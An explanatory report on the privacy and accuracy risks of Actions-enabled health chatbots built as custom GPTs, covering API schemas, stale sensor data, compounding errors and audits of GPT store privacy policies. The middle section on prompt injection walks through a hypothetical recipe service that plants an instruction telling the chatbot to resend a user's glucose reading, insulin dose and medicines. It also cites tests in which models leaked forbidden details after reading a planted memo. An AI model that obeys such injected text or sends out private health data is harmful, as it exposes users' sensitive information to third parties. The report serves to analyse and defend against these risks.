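# Risks of Actions-enabled health chatbots that call external APIs and process live personal data

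## How a health chatbot calls an outside service

An Actions-enabled health chatbot answers questions about health and can exchange data with a computer service outside its own platform while doing so. "Action" is the name that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives to such a link. People who build their own versions of ChatGPT, known as custom GPTs, add Actions so that the chatbot can do things such as fetch a reading from a glucose sensor, search a drug database or book an appointment. Without such a link, a general-purpose chatbot cannot look up a person's latest blood sugar reading. However, using an Action may send personal data to another organisation, the chatbot's answer then depends on what the outside service returns, and users don't see much of this process.

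### The parts of a call

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Its context window is the text it can take into account at one time, which includes the chatbot creator's instructions, the conversation so far, and anything else the platform has placed there. A model produces only text, so it cannot itself connect to a hospital or a sensor company. When the model writes a request in an agreed format, the platform around it, here ChatGPT, opens the connection.

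The outside service determines what a request may contain. An application programming interface, or API, is the set of requests that a service accepts from other software. The model finds these requests in a schema, a file that gives the server's address, the requests it accepts and the parameters of each one. A parameter is one named item of data, such as a birth date or a glucose reading. OpenAI's help page for creators, *Configuring actions in GPTs*, requires the schema to follow OpenAPI, a common standard for describing APIs. The only other component of an Action is its authentication method, which is how the service establishes who is calling.

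Creators have three options for authentication. With no authentication, the service answers anyone, which suits public information such as a weather forecast or a drug label. With an API key, a secret string that the creator stores with the chatbot, the service can recognise the chatbot but not the individual user. With OAuth, a person signs in to an account with one company and agrees to let another company use it. The service then issues a token, a credential limited to certain kinds of access, and the platform attaches it to that person's calls. A chatbot that fetches someone's own laboratory results will normally need OAuth. A chatbot with only an API key or no authentication has to get personal details from the conversation and pass them to the service.

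### One request, step by step

Take an invented diabetes chatbot. A user writes that she is about to go for a forty-minute walk, that she took four units of insulin with lunch, and that she wonders whether to eat something first. Earlier in the conversation she mentioned that her doctor had started her on a beta blocker for blood pressure. The chatbot has one Action, which connects by OAuth to an equally fictional service that receives readings from her glucose sensor. Its schema, cut to the essentials, might look like this:

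```yaml
openapi: 3.1.0
info:
  title: Glucose and Exercise Service
  description: Advises people with diabetes on eating before exercise.
  version: 1.0.0
servers:
  - url: https://api.glucose-service.example
paths:
  /v1/exercise-check:
    get:
      operationId: checkBeforeExercise
      summary: Get latest glucose reading and advice before exercise
      parameters:
        - name: activity
          in: query
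          required: true
          description: Kind of exercise planned
          schema:
            type: string
            enum: [walking, running, cycling, swimming]
        - name: duration_minutes
          in: query
          required: true
          description: Planned length of the exercise in minutes
          schema:
            type: integer
        - name: insulin_units
          in: query
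          required: false
          description: Size of the last mealtime insulin dose
          schema:
            type: number
        - name: notes
          in: query
          required: false
          description: Other health details that may matter
          schema:
            type: string
      responses:
        "200":
          description: Latest reading and advice
```

When someone starts using a custom GPT, the platform loads the creator's description of the chatbot and the specifications of all its Actions into the model's context window, before the model handles the user's question (Wu, Jaff and colleagues, 2025, *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*). If a chatbot has several Actions, perhaps from several companies, their specifications share that one window. In May 2024 the researchers crawled 119,274 custom GPTs and found 4,592 Actions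 embedded in them.

The model next has to determine whether to call the service. According to OpenAI's *Weather.gov example*, a tutorial for creators, ChatGPT uses the description at the top of the schema to determine whether the Action is relevant, and the names and descriptions further down to pick the request and its parameters. The wording of the schema therefore affects how the chatbot behaves. A creator can write instructions telling the chatbot always to check a reading before it advises on food, but these too are only text in the context window, and the model may fail to follow them. The common faults listed in the tutorial include calling the wrong API, making no call, and making the right call with badly filled parameters. The usual fix is to reword the descriptions. These faults are a nuisance with weather forecasts, but in the diabetes case, a model that skips the call can still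 write a fluent answer about snacks and exercise from general knowledge, without using the user's reading.

If the model does choose the call, it writes the input as JSON, a plain format of names and values:

```json
{
  "activity": "walking",
  "duration_minutes": 40,
  "insulin_units": 4,
  "notes": "Started a beta blocker for blood pressure"
}
```

The word "walking" comes from the schema's list of permitted values, and the two numbers come from the user's message. The last line contains a detail she gave without being asked. The model may well include it, because the schema has an open field for other health details and beta blockers can hide the warning signs of low blood sugar, but it might also leave it out. OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* tells creators that ChatGPT may send parts of a conversation to the Action's endpoint, the address that receives the calls. How much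 it sends depends heavily on how the creator wrote the parameters. Without the notes field, this schema would have no obvious place for the drug.

At this point the platform may pause and ask the user to approve the request, depending on the kind of request and on a flag in the schema. ChatGPT then sends it. The full address is the server's address followed by the path, as BYU's *Creating OpenAPI Schemas for Custom GPTs*, a guide from Brigham Young University, explains, and in this example the parameters go on the end:

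```text
GET https://api.glucose-service.example/v1/exercise-check
    ?activity=walking&duration_minutes=40&insulin_units=4
    &notes=Started%20a%20beta%20blocker%20for%20blood%20pressure
```

The request includes the user's token, which the service uses to identify whose sensor to consult. The connection must be encrypted. The round trip can take at most 45 seconds, and the request and reply must each be under 100,000 characters. Actions cannot send or receive images, so a health chatbot could send a written description of a rash but not a photograph. According to OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces*, the owner of an employer's or university's workspace can also restrict the Actions of GPTs built there to approved internet domains. If the list of approved domains is empty, none of those Actions can run.

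Suppose that the service replies:

```json
{
  "glucose_mg_dl": 104,
  "trend": "falling",
  "measured_at": "2026-12-05T14:10:00-05:00",
  "suggested_carbohydrate_g": 15
}
```

The service's reply goes into the context window with the schema, the instructions and the conversation, and the model uses all of it to write its answer. Because the model receives the reply as more text, hostile text in it can pass for an instruction, a weakness known as prompt injection. OpenAI advises services to return raw data and leave the wording to the GPT. The user might therefore read that her glucose is 104 and falling, and that half a banana before she sets off would be sensible, when the service returned fifteen grams of carbohydrate and the model added the banana. Unless the creator's instructions require it, the answer may not distinguish the service's data from the model's additions, and it may also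 omit the time of the reading. OpenAI's *GPT Actions* presents this smoothness as an advantage because people can ask questions and get answers in ordinary language without dealing with the API call.

Many questions take more than one call. In OpenAI's weather tutorial, someone asks what to pack for a weekend in Washington. The model works out the city's latitude and longitude and sends them to the US National Weather Service, which returns a forecast office and a position on its grid. The model sends those values in another call to get the forecast, then uses it to write a packing list. A medicines chatbot could work the same way, with one call to turn a brand name into a drug identifier and another to look up that drug's interactions. If the identifier is wrong, the second call can still succeed but return facts about a different drug.

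### Actions, apps, files and search

Actions are one of several ways a custom GPT receives outside material. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* also lists web search, uploaded files (which OpenAI calls knowledge) and apps. A connected app links to an outside account or service, usually one the user signs in to.

| Connection | Where the material comes from | Who picks the source | In the diabetes example |
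|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Public web pages | The search tool and the model, when the question arrives | A hospital's page on insulin and exercise |
| Uploaded file | A document stored in the chatbot | The creator, in advance | A leaflet on snacks before exercise |
| Connected app | An outside account or service | The user, or an administrator | The user's calendar |
| Action | An API listed in the creator's schema | The creator, in advance | The glucose sensor service |

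These connections also differ in what they send out. An uploaded file sits inside the platform, and the chatbot can read it without contacting a third party. A web search sends out a query, and OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* notes that ChatGPT can use information from apps to shape its searches. An Action sends named parameters to a company that the creator picked and the user may never have heard of. OpenAI does not audit or control how these outside services use or store the data.

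A custom GPT can use either apps or Actions, but not both at once. Custom GPTs do not use ChatGPT's saved memories or earlier conversations, so the material available to an Action is mostly what the current conversation contains. On the web version, a user can bring a GPT into a conversation already under way, and the GPT then has everything said up to that point as context. Apps, the newer kind of connection, can have access to more personal data when connected in ordinary ChatGPT, because they may also draw on saved memories and see the user's IP address and approximate location.

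A call can read information, such as a laboratory result, or write to the outside system, changing something there, such as by rescheduling an appointment or requesting a repeat prescription. This distinction helps in judging what damage a mistaken call could do, but it is a poor guide to privacy. The exercise check above uses GET, the web's standard method for fetching information, and changes nothing at the sensor company, but it still discloses an insulin dose and the name of a class of drug.

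Live data is data that the chatbot fetches from its source when the question arrives, while synced data is a stored copy that the platform refreshes at intervals. The exercise check is live. A product that copies a user's medical records into ChatGPT and answers from the copy uses synced data, which may be out of date. Live data can also be old. If the sensor last reached its server three hours ago, a live call returns a three-hour-old reading, so the reply should include a field for the time of measurement.

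The usual format for hospital records is FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources). FHIR divides a record into standard units called resources, with one for the patient, one for each prescription, and one for each laboratory value or other observation. An observation typically carries a code for what the laboratory measured, a value, a unit and a date. Software with a hospital's FHIR base address can request, for instance, all of one patient's observations with the code for HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past two to three months. Because hospitals share the format, the same kind of request works at many of them, with adjustments. FHIR specifies where the value and its date belong, but the entry can still be wrong, and the record can still lack a test that another hospital carried out and never shared.

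### Where the technology stands in December 2026

OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs, and Actions with them, on every plan, but the published dates are for Enterprise. In affected Enterprise workspaces, creation of new GPTs ended on 26 October 2026, and the standard retirement date is 11 December. Workspaces with an approved deferral, and those under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, have until 28 February 2027, although OpenAI's general page on GPTs still gives 11 February. Personal account holders can no longer create GPTs but can still use existing ones for now.

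People can lose a health chatbot in this way even if they don't belong to an affected organisation. According to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*, a public GPT made in an affected Enterprise workspace is retired along with that workspace's other GPTs, even for people who use it from a personal account. People who had access to the GPT may not have access to its replacement.

The replacements are plugins. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* describes a plugin as a package that can hold skills (written instructions for a task), connected apps, or both. Creators may be able to migrate a GPT's instructions and knowledge files into a plugin. Custom Actions do not transfer automatically, so whoever ran the diabetes chatbot would have to build and test a new connection to the sensor service.

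Plugins connect to outside services in much the same way as Actions. According to OpenAI's *Plugin architecture*, developers connect outside systems through an MCP server, a program that follows the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to tools. The server defines the tools the model can call, the input and output schemas for each tool, and the sign-in requirements. The model still picks a tool, fills in parameters and writes from the result. The biggest change is in when a call can happen. A user had to choose a custom GPT deliberately, whereas ChatGPT uses an installed plugin automatically when it seems relevant to a request. Some apps can also start a task when an event occurs, such as the arrival of an email, without a new request from the user, although OpenAI turns this off by default in its product for healthcare organisations. Research on Actions, including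 the crawl by Wu and colleagues, therefore applies to plugins only by inference. The inference is fairly strong for how a call works, which is nearly the same, and weaker for how often people's health details leave the platform, since that depends on habits and defaults that have changed.

OpenAI's own health products connect to records without custom Actions. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced the consumer product on 7 January 2026 as a separate space within ChatGPT for health conversations. A limited group of users tried it, and more than 70 per cent of their health-related conversations took place outside that space. The broader release, which OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced on 23 July, therefore lets ChatGPT use connected health information in any conversation, with the user's permission. It is for adults in the United States on free and paid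 plans. They can connect medical records from supported US hospital systems, the clinic chain One Medical and the laboratory-testing company Function Health, as well as Apple Health, which can pass on readings from wearables and fitness apps. Health in ChatGPT works from synced data, which OpenAI warns may be incomplete or out of date. For example, a medication may stay on the list after the person has stopped taking it. OpenAI asks users to check important details against the original source.

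ChatGPT for Healthcare is a separate workspace product that hospitals and other health organisations buy for their staff. Fierce Healthcare's *ChatGPT for Healthcare unveils new integrations with Epic, public health data sources* reports that it was announced in January 2026, and that ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version for clinical tasks such as documentation and medical research, followed in April. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare* describes a search tool that answers clinical questions with citations to studies and guidelines, and links to an organisation's internal documents. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) introduced the additions that matter most here, a link to patient records and a set of connectors to public data.

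The record link is a plugin for Epic, a widely used electronic health record system. According to OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*, an administrator enters the organisation's FHIR address, and each clinician then signs in through OAuth with their own Epic account. ChatGPT can so reach only the charts that the clinician may already open. It can retrieve notes, medications, conditions, visits and laboratory results, but it cannot change the record, place orders or message patients. Individual ChatGPT for Clinicians accounts do not include the plugin.

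The other plugin, Healthcare Public Data, searches nine official sources and does not access patients' charts. The sources include PubMed for research papers, ClinicalTrials.gov for trials, DailyMed for drug labels, RxNorm for standard drug names and a database of Medicare coverage rules. A pharmacist can use the plugin to confirm the current warnings on a label. Eligible clinicians in the United States can install it on their individual accounts.

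## Why outside calls and live data change the risk

The argument that outside calls make a health chatbot riskier is based mainly on reasoning about its design. In *Do No Harm?*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026) study 6,233 medical GPTs in OpenAI's store. They write that careless or dishonest creators pose a greater threat when a GPT has Actions, because it then connects to external APIs and processes real-time data. The claim is plausible, but only 170 of those GPTs had Actions, and none of the study's four research questions involves comparing answers from GPTs with and without them.

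Outside calls and live data change the risk for four reasons. A call can send personal data beyond the platform's control. If the outside source is wrong, the answer will usually be wrong too. Text from outside enters the same context window as the creator's instructions. The user sees the answer but usually not the exchange that produced it. These reasons follow from how the chatbot is built, so they apply even to one that has never harmed anyone. They don't establish how often harm follows or whether the calls prevent more mistakes than they introduce.

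### Personal data leaves the platform

Once the diabetes chatbot has sent its request, information about the user's insulin dose and new blood pressure drug is on a computer that OpenAI does not run. Deleting the chat in ChatGPT would not by itself remove that information. OpenAI also does not let the creators of GPTs read users' conversations, but a creator who runs the service behind an Action receives whatever the model puts in the parameters.

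Platforms mostly control whether a chatbot may call a service, and have less control over what the chatbot writes in each field. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a gap between access and authorisation. A model may have good reason to see a detail without permission to send it to every destination, and ordinary tool permissions do not capture this difference. In the paper's test with invented profiles, every model wrote forbidden details into at least one request after reading a planted memo that described those details as necessary.

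A chatbot has to send some data to an outside service to fetch anything from it, so we need a way to tell proper transfers from improper ones. The most common approach comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who proposed in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that the gathering and spreading of information should fit the norms of its setting. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) calls contextual integrity the de facto standard framework for reasoning about privacy in language-model agents.

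Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, not as secrecy. She holds that a norm for such a flow has five parameters: the subject of the information, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information passes, such as "in confidence", "with consent" or "required by law". If a description omits one of the five, people may disagree about whether the flow is acceptable because they are imagining different cases.

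The following comparison applies the parameters to the diabetes example:

| Parameter | Telling a doctor | Calling the sensor service |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The patient | The user |
| Sender | The patient | ChatGPT, on the user's behalf |
| Recipient | A doctor | A sensor company |
| Type of information | Insulin dose, new blood pressure drug | The same |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for treatment | Under the company's terms, perhaps with no separate decision by the user |

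The sender, the recipient and the transmission principle all change between the two columns, while the information stays the same. A test based only on the data's sensitivity would therefore treat both columns alike. Bit by Bit's *Privacy* gives a simpler case. Many people would not mind their doctor sharing their records with another doctor, but would object if the doctor sold the same records to a marketing company.

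Nissenbaum starts with a presumption in favour of settled norms, but she does not reject every departure from them, because that would rule out every new technology. She then weighs the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. Those purposes matter a great deal in healthcare, because patients who fear that their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which harms their health and sometimes other people's.

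By this standard, sending the insulin dose to the sensor company is probably proper, because the user signed in to that company's service and the dose bears on the advice she wanted. It would be improper for the company to tell an employer or an advertiser which drug she takes, since neither has any part in her care. The answer is less clear if the company keeps the note to improve its products. The recipient is the same and only the use has changed, and use is not one of the five parameters, although Nissenbaum now thinks it may need to be.

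Contextual integrity is also stricter than "notice and choice", under which a company has done enough if it tells people what it does and lets them refuse. If a user approves the call when ChatGPT asks, her consent is one fact about the flow and does not by itself make the flow proper. Ordinary users may not agree. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) describes a survey experiment with 300 ChatGPT users in the United States, whose answers suggest that they put procedural safeguards ahead of how trustworthy the recipient is. People may care more about procedure than Nissenbaum's theory allows, or chatbots may be too new for norms about them to have settled, and one survey isn't enough to tell which.

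### Small errors add up

A chatbot that answers from fetched data has to get several things right in a row. Suppose that someone asks for a patient's latest laboratory result. The system must find the right patient, pick the right field, get the current value instead of an old one, and read that value correctly. As an illustration, give these steps success probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.97. The numbers are invented, and researchers have measured real error rates only in tests of particular models and record systems. If the steps are independent, the chance that all four succeed is

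```text
0.99 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 0.885
```

About 11.5 per cent of answers are therefore wrong, even though no single step fails more than 5 per cent of the time. If checks catch 60 per cent of the wrong answers, about 4.6 per cent of all requests still produce a wrong answer that gets through. If the system withholds the answers it catches instead of correcting them, about 4.9 per cent of the answers users see are wrong.

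Multiplying the four numbers assumes that success at one step does not depend on success at the others. In practice it often will, because a patient's messy record may cause trouble at every step. The total error rate can range from 5 per cent, the rate of the worst step, if the failures all fall on the same difficult cases, to 12 per cent if they never coincide. Multiplying gives a figure near the top of that range, so a wrong assumption would mostly make the chain look less reliable than it is.

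The assumption about the checks matters more. A check that compares the answer with the service's reply can catch a misread number or a wrong field. But a reply about the wrong patient, or one that contains last year's result, may look correct. If the check catches 60 per cent of field and reading errors and none of the others, about 8 per cent of requests still end in a wrong answer. A second check of the same kind would help less than its catch rate suggests, because it would miss many of the same errors.

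The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) lists errors that compound across a workflow as one way an agent can end up taking consequential actions outside its intended scope. In a health chatbot, the damage depends heavily on which value is wrong, but the arithmetic above counts a misdated cholesterol result and a missed drug allergy as one error each.

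### A correct reading can be out of date

Live data adds an error that is easy to miss, because the number may be exactly what the source recorded. As a second illustration, suppose that the glucose service returns a reading of 150 mg/dL. The reading is 45 minutes old, and the user's glucose was falling by 2 mg/dL a minute. If it has kept falling at that rate, her glucose now is

```text
150 − (2 × 45) = 60 mg/dL
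```

Her glucose would have fallen below 70 mg/dL, the usual threshold for low glucose, five minutes ago. A forty-minute walk may seem reasonable at 150, but at 60 she needs sugar first. Checking the chatbot's answer against the service's reply would show no error, because the service returned the right person's data from the right field and the model copied it correctly.

The straight line is a simplification, since glucose rarely falls at a constant rate for that long. If it had fallen by an average of only 1 mg/dL a minute, she would now be at 105. Any average fall faster than about 1.8 mg/dL a minute would put her below 70. The chatbot therefore cannot calculate her present glucose from an old reading, even with a trend attached, but it can determine that the reading is too old to rely on. That age limit depends on the measurement, since a glucose reading may be useless within the hour,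 while an HbA1c result from last week is still useful.

The delay can also arise inside the conversation. The user might get a fresh reading, take a long phone call, and come back to ask whether she can set off now. Because a reading is already in the context window, the model may not fetch another. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) describes this failure in agents generally. They may rely on an outdated observation and skip a call they need, or make needless calls for information unlikely to have changed. *ChronoState* (2026) points to the same problem in real-time sensing, where a system has to decide whether an old state is still usable. In the diabetes chatbot, ordinary software could compare the reading's timestamp with the clock and require a new call after, say, ten minutes, so that the check would not depend on the model noticing how much time had passed.

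### Three properties that are worse together

Outsiders can use prompt injection to attack a chatbot through the content it fetches. As Wu, Wu and Zheng point out in *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025), someone who can alter the web pages, files or API responses that a GPT fetches can indirectly write into its conversation. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that developers can prevent SQL injection, an older attack on databases, by strictly separating commands from data in each request. A language model only predicts what text comes next, so training and warning labels can make it less likely to obey hostile text but may never rule it out. David C advises assuming the worst case, in which an attacker can directly use the chatbot's tools, and limiting what those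 tools can do.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. With all three, an attacker can plant an instruction in the content, and the model may then collect the private data and send it out.

The original diabetes chatbot has private data and an outbound channel, but its only outside source is the sensor company. If that company is honest, and nobody else can write text into its replies, an attacker has no obvious way in. Suppose the creator adds a second Action, which searches an equally fictional recipe service for snacks. The service's operators add an instruction to one recipe to repeat the search with the user's glucose reading, insulin dose and medicines in the query, so that the assistant can "adjust the portion". If the model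 follows the instruction, those details end up in the service's logs as part of an ordinary search.

This theft requires all three properties. Without health details in the conversation, there would be nothing worth stealing. If no attacker could write to the recipe source, the hostile line would not be there, although the model might still send more data than it needed to. If the recipes came from an uploaded file and the chatbot had no way to send data out, the line could spoil the answer but could not extract the data. The creator might have reviewed each Action separately and found nothing alarming, because the danger comes from having both Actions in one context window.

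Actions offer some protection here. The schema fixes the server address, so the hostile recipe cannot simply direct the data to any website the attacker chooses. The attacker needs a channel that sends the data somewhere they can read it, and the recipe service's own search provides one. Web search could be another, although OpenAI says some connected sources restrict it.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends Willison's idea to actions that change something. It recommends that, until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of three properties in a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. The rule covers a chatbot that reads a hostile message and cancels a scan, even if no data leaves. But Meta notes that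 it does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or misinformation in its response, which is a large gap for health chatbots because a wrong answer may itself hurt someone.

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, an optional ChatGPT setting, aims to stop private data from leaving through outside connections. It limits web browsing to cached pages and, on personal accounts, blocks live access to outside services when that access conflicts with its protections. OpenAI says the setting does not guarantee against data leaks, that a hostile instruction in an uploaded file could still cause an incorrect answer, and that search results may be out of date. For a health chatbot, cutting off live connections helps protect private data but makes outdated answers more likely.

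Newer models may be less vulnerable to prompt injection. Willison reported in August 2026 that none of 720 injection attempts had succeeded against three Anthropic models in a test of the company's coding tool, but wanted more independent confirmation. The result is encouraging, but it may not apply to a health chatbot with Actions, because the coding tool is a different system with its own safeguards.

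### The user sees only the answer

The fourth premise makes problems arising from the others harder to correct, because Actions normally hide both the request and the API's reply from the user. If she could see the request, she might object to the mention of a beta blocker in the notes field. If she could see the reply, she might notice that the reading was 45 minutes old, or that a recipe contained an instruction to the assistant.

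An approval prompt helps if it shows the actual values and the user reads them, but there is reason to doubt that users do. Willison recounts a study that Anthropic published alongside the injection test, in which only 13.6 per cent of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command that appeared partway through a coding session. People asking about their own health may pay more attention, or less if they are worried and want an answer quickly.

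Another possible safeguard is an audit trail. Li (2023), in *Security Implications of AI Chatbots in Health Care*, argues that a chatbot cannot assure users of their privacy unless they can request a record of who accessed their information, when and why. An audit trail could expose a bad transfer, but it would not bring the data back. To explain a wrong answer, it would also need to include what the source returned and when the source took the measurement.

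### The case that outside calls reduce risk

The best objection to the argument is that fetched data may be much more accurate than the model's memory, which is clearly right for some questions. Training cannot give a model someone's glucose reading from this afternoon, and a drug label may have changed since the model was trained. The fair comparison is therefore with what the person would otherwise have relied on, which is unlikely to be perfect.

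In the four-step illustration, the chatbot gets the right value 88.5 per cent of the time before any checks. If the user would otherwise have relied on a remembered value that was right 80 per cent of the time, the call cuts her errors from 20 to 11.5 per cent. If she would otherwise have read the sensor's own display, correctly 99 times in 100, the call raises her errors from 1 to 11.5 per cent. A chatbot without an Action might also reply that it has no glucose reading for her and tell her to check, which is better than confidently quoting an old one. The objection is therefore right that calls do not always make answers less accurate, but it does not show that they make answers more accurate in a given product.

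People also give health information to chatbots that have no Actions. Li gives the example of a physician who types a patient's name and condition into ChatGPT to get a letter to an insurer. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, nearly half of respondents said they had discussed health topics with ChatGPT. For these people, an Action is not the first disclosure, and it could even reduce how much they disclose, because someone who can fetch one laboratory value has less reason to paste in a whole discharge letter.

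But pasting sends the text to the platform, and a call can send it on to another company. Users choose the text they paste, whereas the model selects what goes into a call and may include something from much earlier in the conversation. People who paste health data also don't necessarily accept every later transfer. In the same survey, 82 per cent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. The objection does show that Actions aren't responsible for all the health data in a conversation, but sending that data to another company still needs to be justified.

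Some calls expose very little data, and the risk from their design is small. OpenAI's weather example sends a pair of coordinates and then a position on a forecast grid. A search for a drug's label can send just the drug's name, without an account. If every parameter is a number or a choice from a short list, the model has little room to add unnecessary details. A reply that contains only numbers also gives an attacker little room to write instructions.

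A call does not belong in this group just because it is read-only, as the exercise check showed. In its advice on trusted apps, OpenAI rates read actions as less risky than write actions for data leaks, but warns that they can still supply the sensitive data an attacker wants. Even a drug name can reveal a diagnosis if the service can identify the person asking. To rely on this objection, a creator has to restrict the fields, the identity attached to the call and the destination.

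Two of the premises, that data can leave and that replies share a context with instructions, describe the design and need little measurement. Researchers need to measure how much unnecessary health data real calls carry, and how often hostile replies succeed against current models with the safeguards that products use. To test the premise about inherited errors, they need failure rates for each step and evidence on whether the checks miss the same cases. For the premise about visibility, they need to test whether users notice a wrong recipient or an old timestamp when the interface shows it. To find out whether calls help on balance, they would have to put the same questions to the same chatbot with and without its Action and count the right, wrong and withheld answers.

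## What audits of published health chatbots found

Most measurements of published chatbots with Actions come from three audits of OpenAI's GPT store. In each audit, researchers collected public information about a large number of GPTs and checked their privacy policies. Ogundoyin and colleagues looked only at medical GPTs. Wu and colleagues covered GPTs of every kind, as did *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* (Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2026), so health chatbots are only a small part of the data in both of those audits.

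| Audit | Date of data | What the researchers examined |
|---|---|---|
| Ogundoyin and colleagues | January 2026 | Public listings of 6,233 medical GPTs, 170 of them with Actions |
| Wu and colleagues | May 2024 | Schemas and privacy policies of 4,592 Actions |
| Carrillo and colleagues | April 2024, plus an existing dataset | 44,102 parameters in the schemas of 5,286 GPTs, and the matching privacy policies |

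### Missing privacy policies

Ogundoyin and colleagues searched the store for 171 medical keywords and found 9,245 GPTs. They read the names, descriptions and suggested opening questions and removed 3,012 GPTs that had nothing to do with health. Of the 6,233 that remained, 71 per cent could search the web, but only 170 (2.73 per cent) had Actions. Fewer than 100 conversations had taken place with 86 per cent of the 6,233.

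A public GPT with an Action is supposed to link to a privacy policy, but the researchers could open one for only 73 of the 170. For 62 of the other 97, they found no outside domain, so they could not tell which company's policy to look up. An Action cannot work without a server address, so these chatbots presumably send data somewhere that the public listing doesn't show. The remaining 35 had a domain but no accessible policy. In 13 cases the link was broken, in 11 the service no longer ran, in 8 the link apparently led to an official website instead of a policy, and in 3 the domain name did not work.

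The paper's figure of 57 per cent without an adequate policy combines the 62 GPTs that had no listed domain with the 32 per cent of the other 108 that had a listed domain but no accessible policy. Even 32 per cent is a lot for software that may handle health details. Users of the 62 GPTs without a listed domain are worse off, because they can't tell which company to ask about their data.

One creator made 35 of the Actions-enabled GPTs that the paper counts as noncompliant, and another made 10. If all 45 belong to the group of 97, which seems likely, these two creators made nearly half of that group. The noncompliant GPTs averaged 984 conversations each, and the most popular had more than 25,000.

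The researchers then extracted the text of 38 policies, fewer than 73 perhaps because creators often reused the same policy. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model, scored each policy against privacy standards, and nearly 70 per cent (about 26 policies) fell below the researchers' cut-off of 0.45. Common gaps were in data sharing, cookies, analytics, users' rights and the legal basis for processing data. The researchers also reviewed all 38 policies themselves and mostly agreed with the model, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The scores are therefore probably a fair reading of the documents, but they don't measure whether a policy matches what the Action sends. A policy could score well by covering cookies and users' rights thoroughly without mentioning that the chatbot sends insulin doses.

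Wu and colleagues found policies far more often, downloading one for 94 per cent of Actions. But they counted a policy as available if the link returned anything. Among the policies that turned up for at least four different Actions, 27 per cent were empty, a third belonged to another service, such as GitHub or Google, and nearly 4 per cent were tracking pixels, the one-dot images that websites use to log visits. Wu and colleagues also counted Actions, while the other study counted GPTs, and the two studies were 20 months apart. The gap between 94 and 43 per cent is therefore weak evidence that disclosure got worse, or that it is worse in health.

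### What the schemas ask for

A chatbot can have a readable privacy policy that leaves out much of the data it sends. Policy traceability is how far a privacy policy names the data that a chatbot's schema allows it to send. Carrillo and colleagues use three grades:

- **Complete:** the policy mentions every type of personal data in the schema.
- **Partial:** the policy mentions only some of the types, or uses vague phrases such as "personal information".
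- **Broken:** the policy is missing or unreachable, or mentions none of the types.

For the invented diabetes chatbot, a complete policy would have to mention insulin doses and the health details users might enter in the notes field. The statement "we may collect personal information" alone would earn a partial grade.

The researchers started from 343,122 GPTs, of which 8,192 had at least one Action, and kept the 5,286 whose parameters they could extract consistently. They labelled 775 parameters by hand, trained a classifier on them, and used it to sort all 44,102 parameters into categories such as email address, birth date and medical history. They used other software to extract the types of data disclosed as collected in each privacy policy, and a language model to match these to the same categories.

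About 35 per cent of the parameters fell into a personal or sensitive category. These categories are broad, since they include 2,493 parameters for a language and 2,568 for a web address, which often reveal little about a person. Without those two categories, the share is 23 per cent.

Policy traceability was complete for 792 GPTs (15 per cent), partial for 2,258 (43 per cent) and broken for 2,004 (38 per cent). The software could not process the policies of the other 232, which were not in English. The 15 per cent figure overstates disclosure, because 753 of the 792 GPTs had no personal data in their schemas and so had nothing to disclose. The other 39 could send personal data and disclosed all of it, which is about 1 per cent of the more than 3,900 GPTs with at least one personal-data parameter.

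The classifier found 98 parameters for medical history. Of the 21 GPTs with such parameters that the researchers graded, 11 had broken traceability, 10 had partial and none had complete. Errors in the classifier are unlikely to explain this result, because in validation it found 95 per cent of the medical-history parameters with no false positives, although the validation set contained only 21 of them. GPTs with medical-history parameters had 8,258 conversations in total, compared with almost a million for GPTs that asked for a CV.

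If about 1 per cent of GPTs that handle personal data disclose all of it, the most likely number among 21 is none, so the zero does not show that health chatbots disclose less than others. The researchers also tested whether policy quality varied with the type of data and found no significant association for health data. The policies were most often broken for GPTs that handle financial or employment data.

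One medical assistant had parameters for eleven types of personal information, including patient ID, hospital location, birth date, home address, phone number, email address and full name. Carrillo and colleagues present this as excessive collection, which it may be, but the list of parameters alone does not establish that. A hospital may need a name and birth date as well as an ID to avoid opening the wrong person's record. The home address is harder to justify, unless the assistant arranges home visits or deliveries.

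Wu and colleagues checked whether each Action's privacy policy disclosed the types of data the Action collected. They used GPT-4o to sort the data descriptions in each Action's schema into 145 types, then had a language model compare each type with the relevant sentences of the policy. Disclosures were classed as clear, vague, omitted, ambiguous (the policy contradicts itself) or incorrect (the policy denies collecting the data). Only 5.8 per cent of Actions clearly disclosed their data collection. Nearly half disclosed more than half of their data types, either clearly or vaguely. The researchers found no disclosures for health data.

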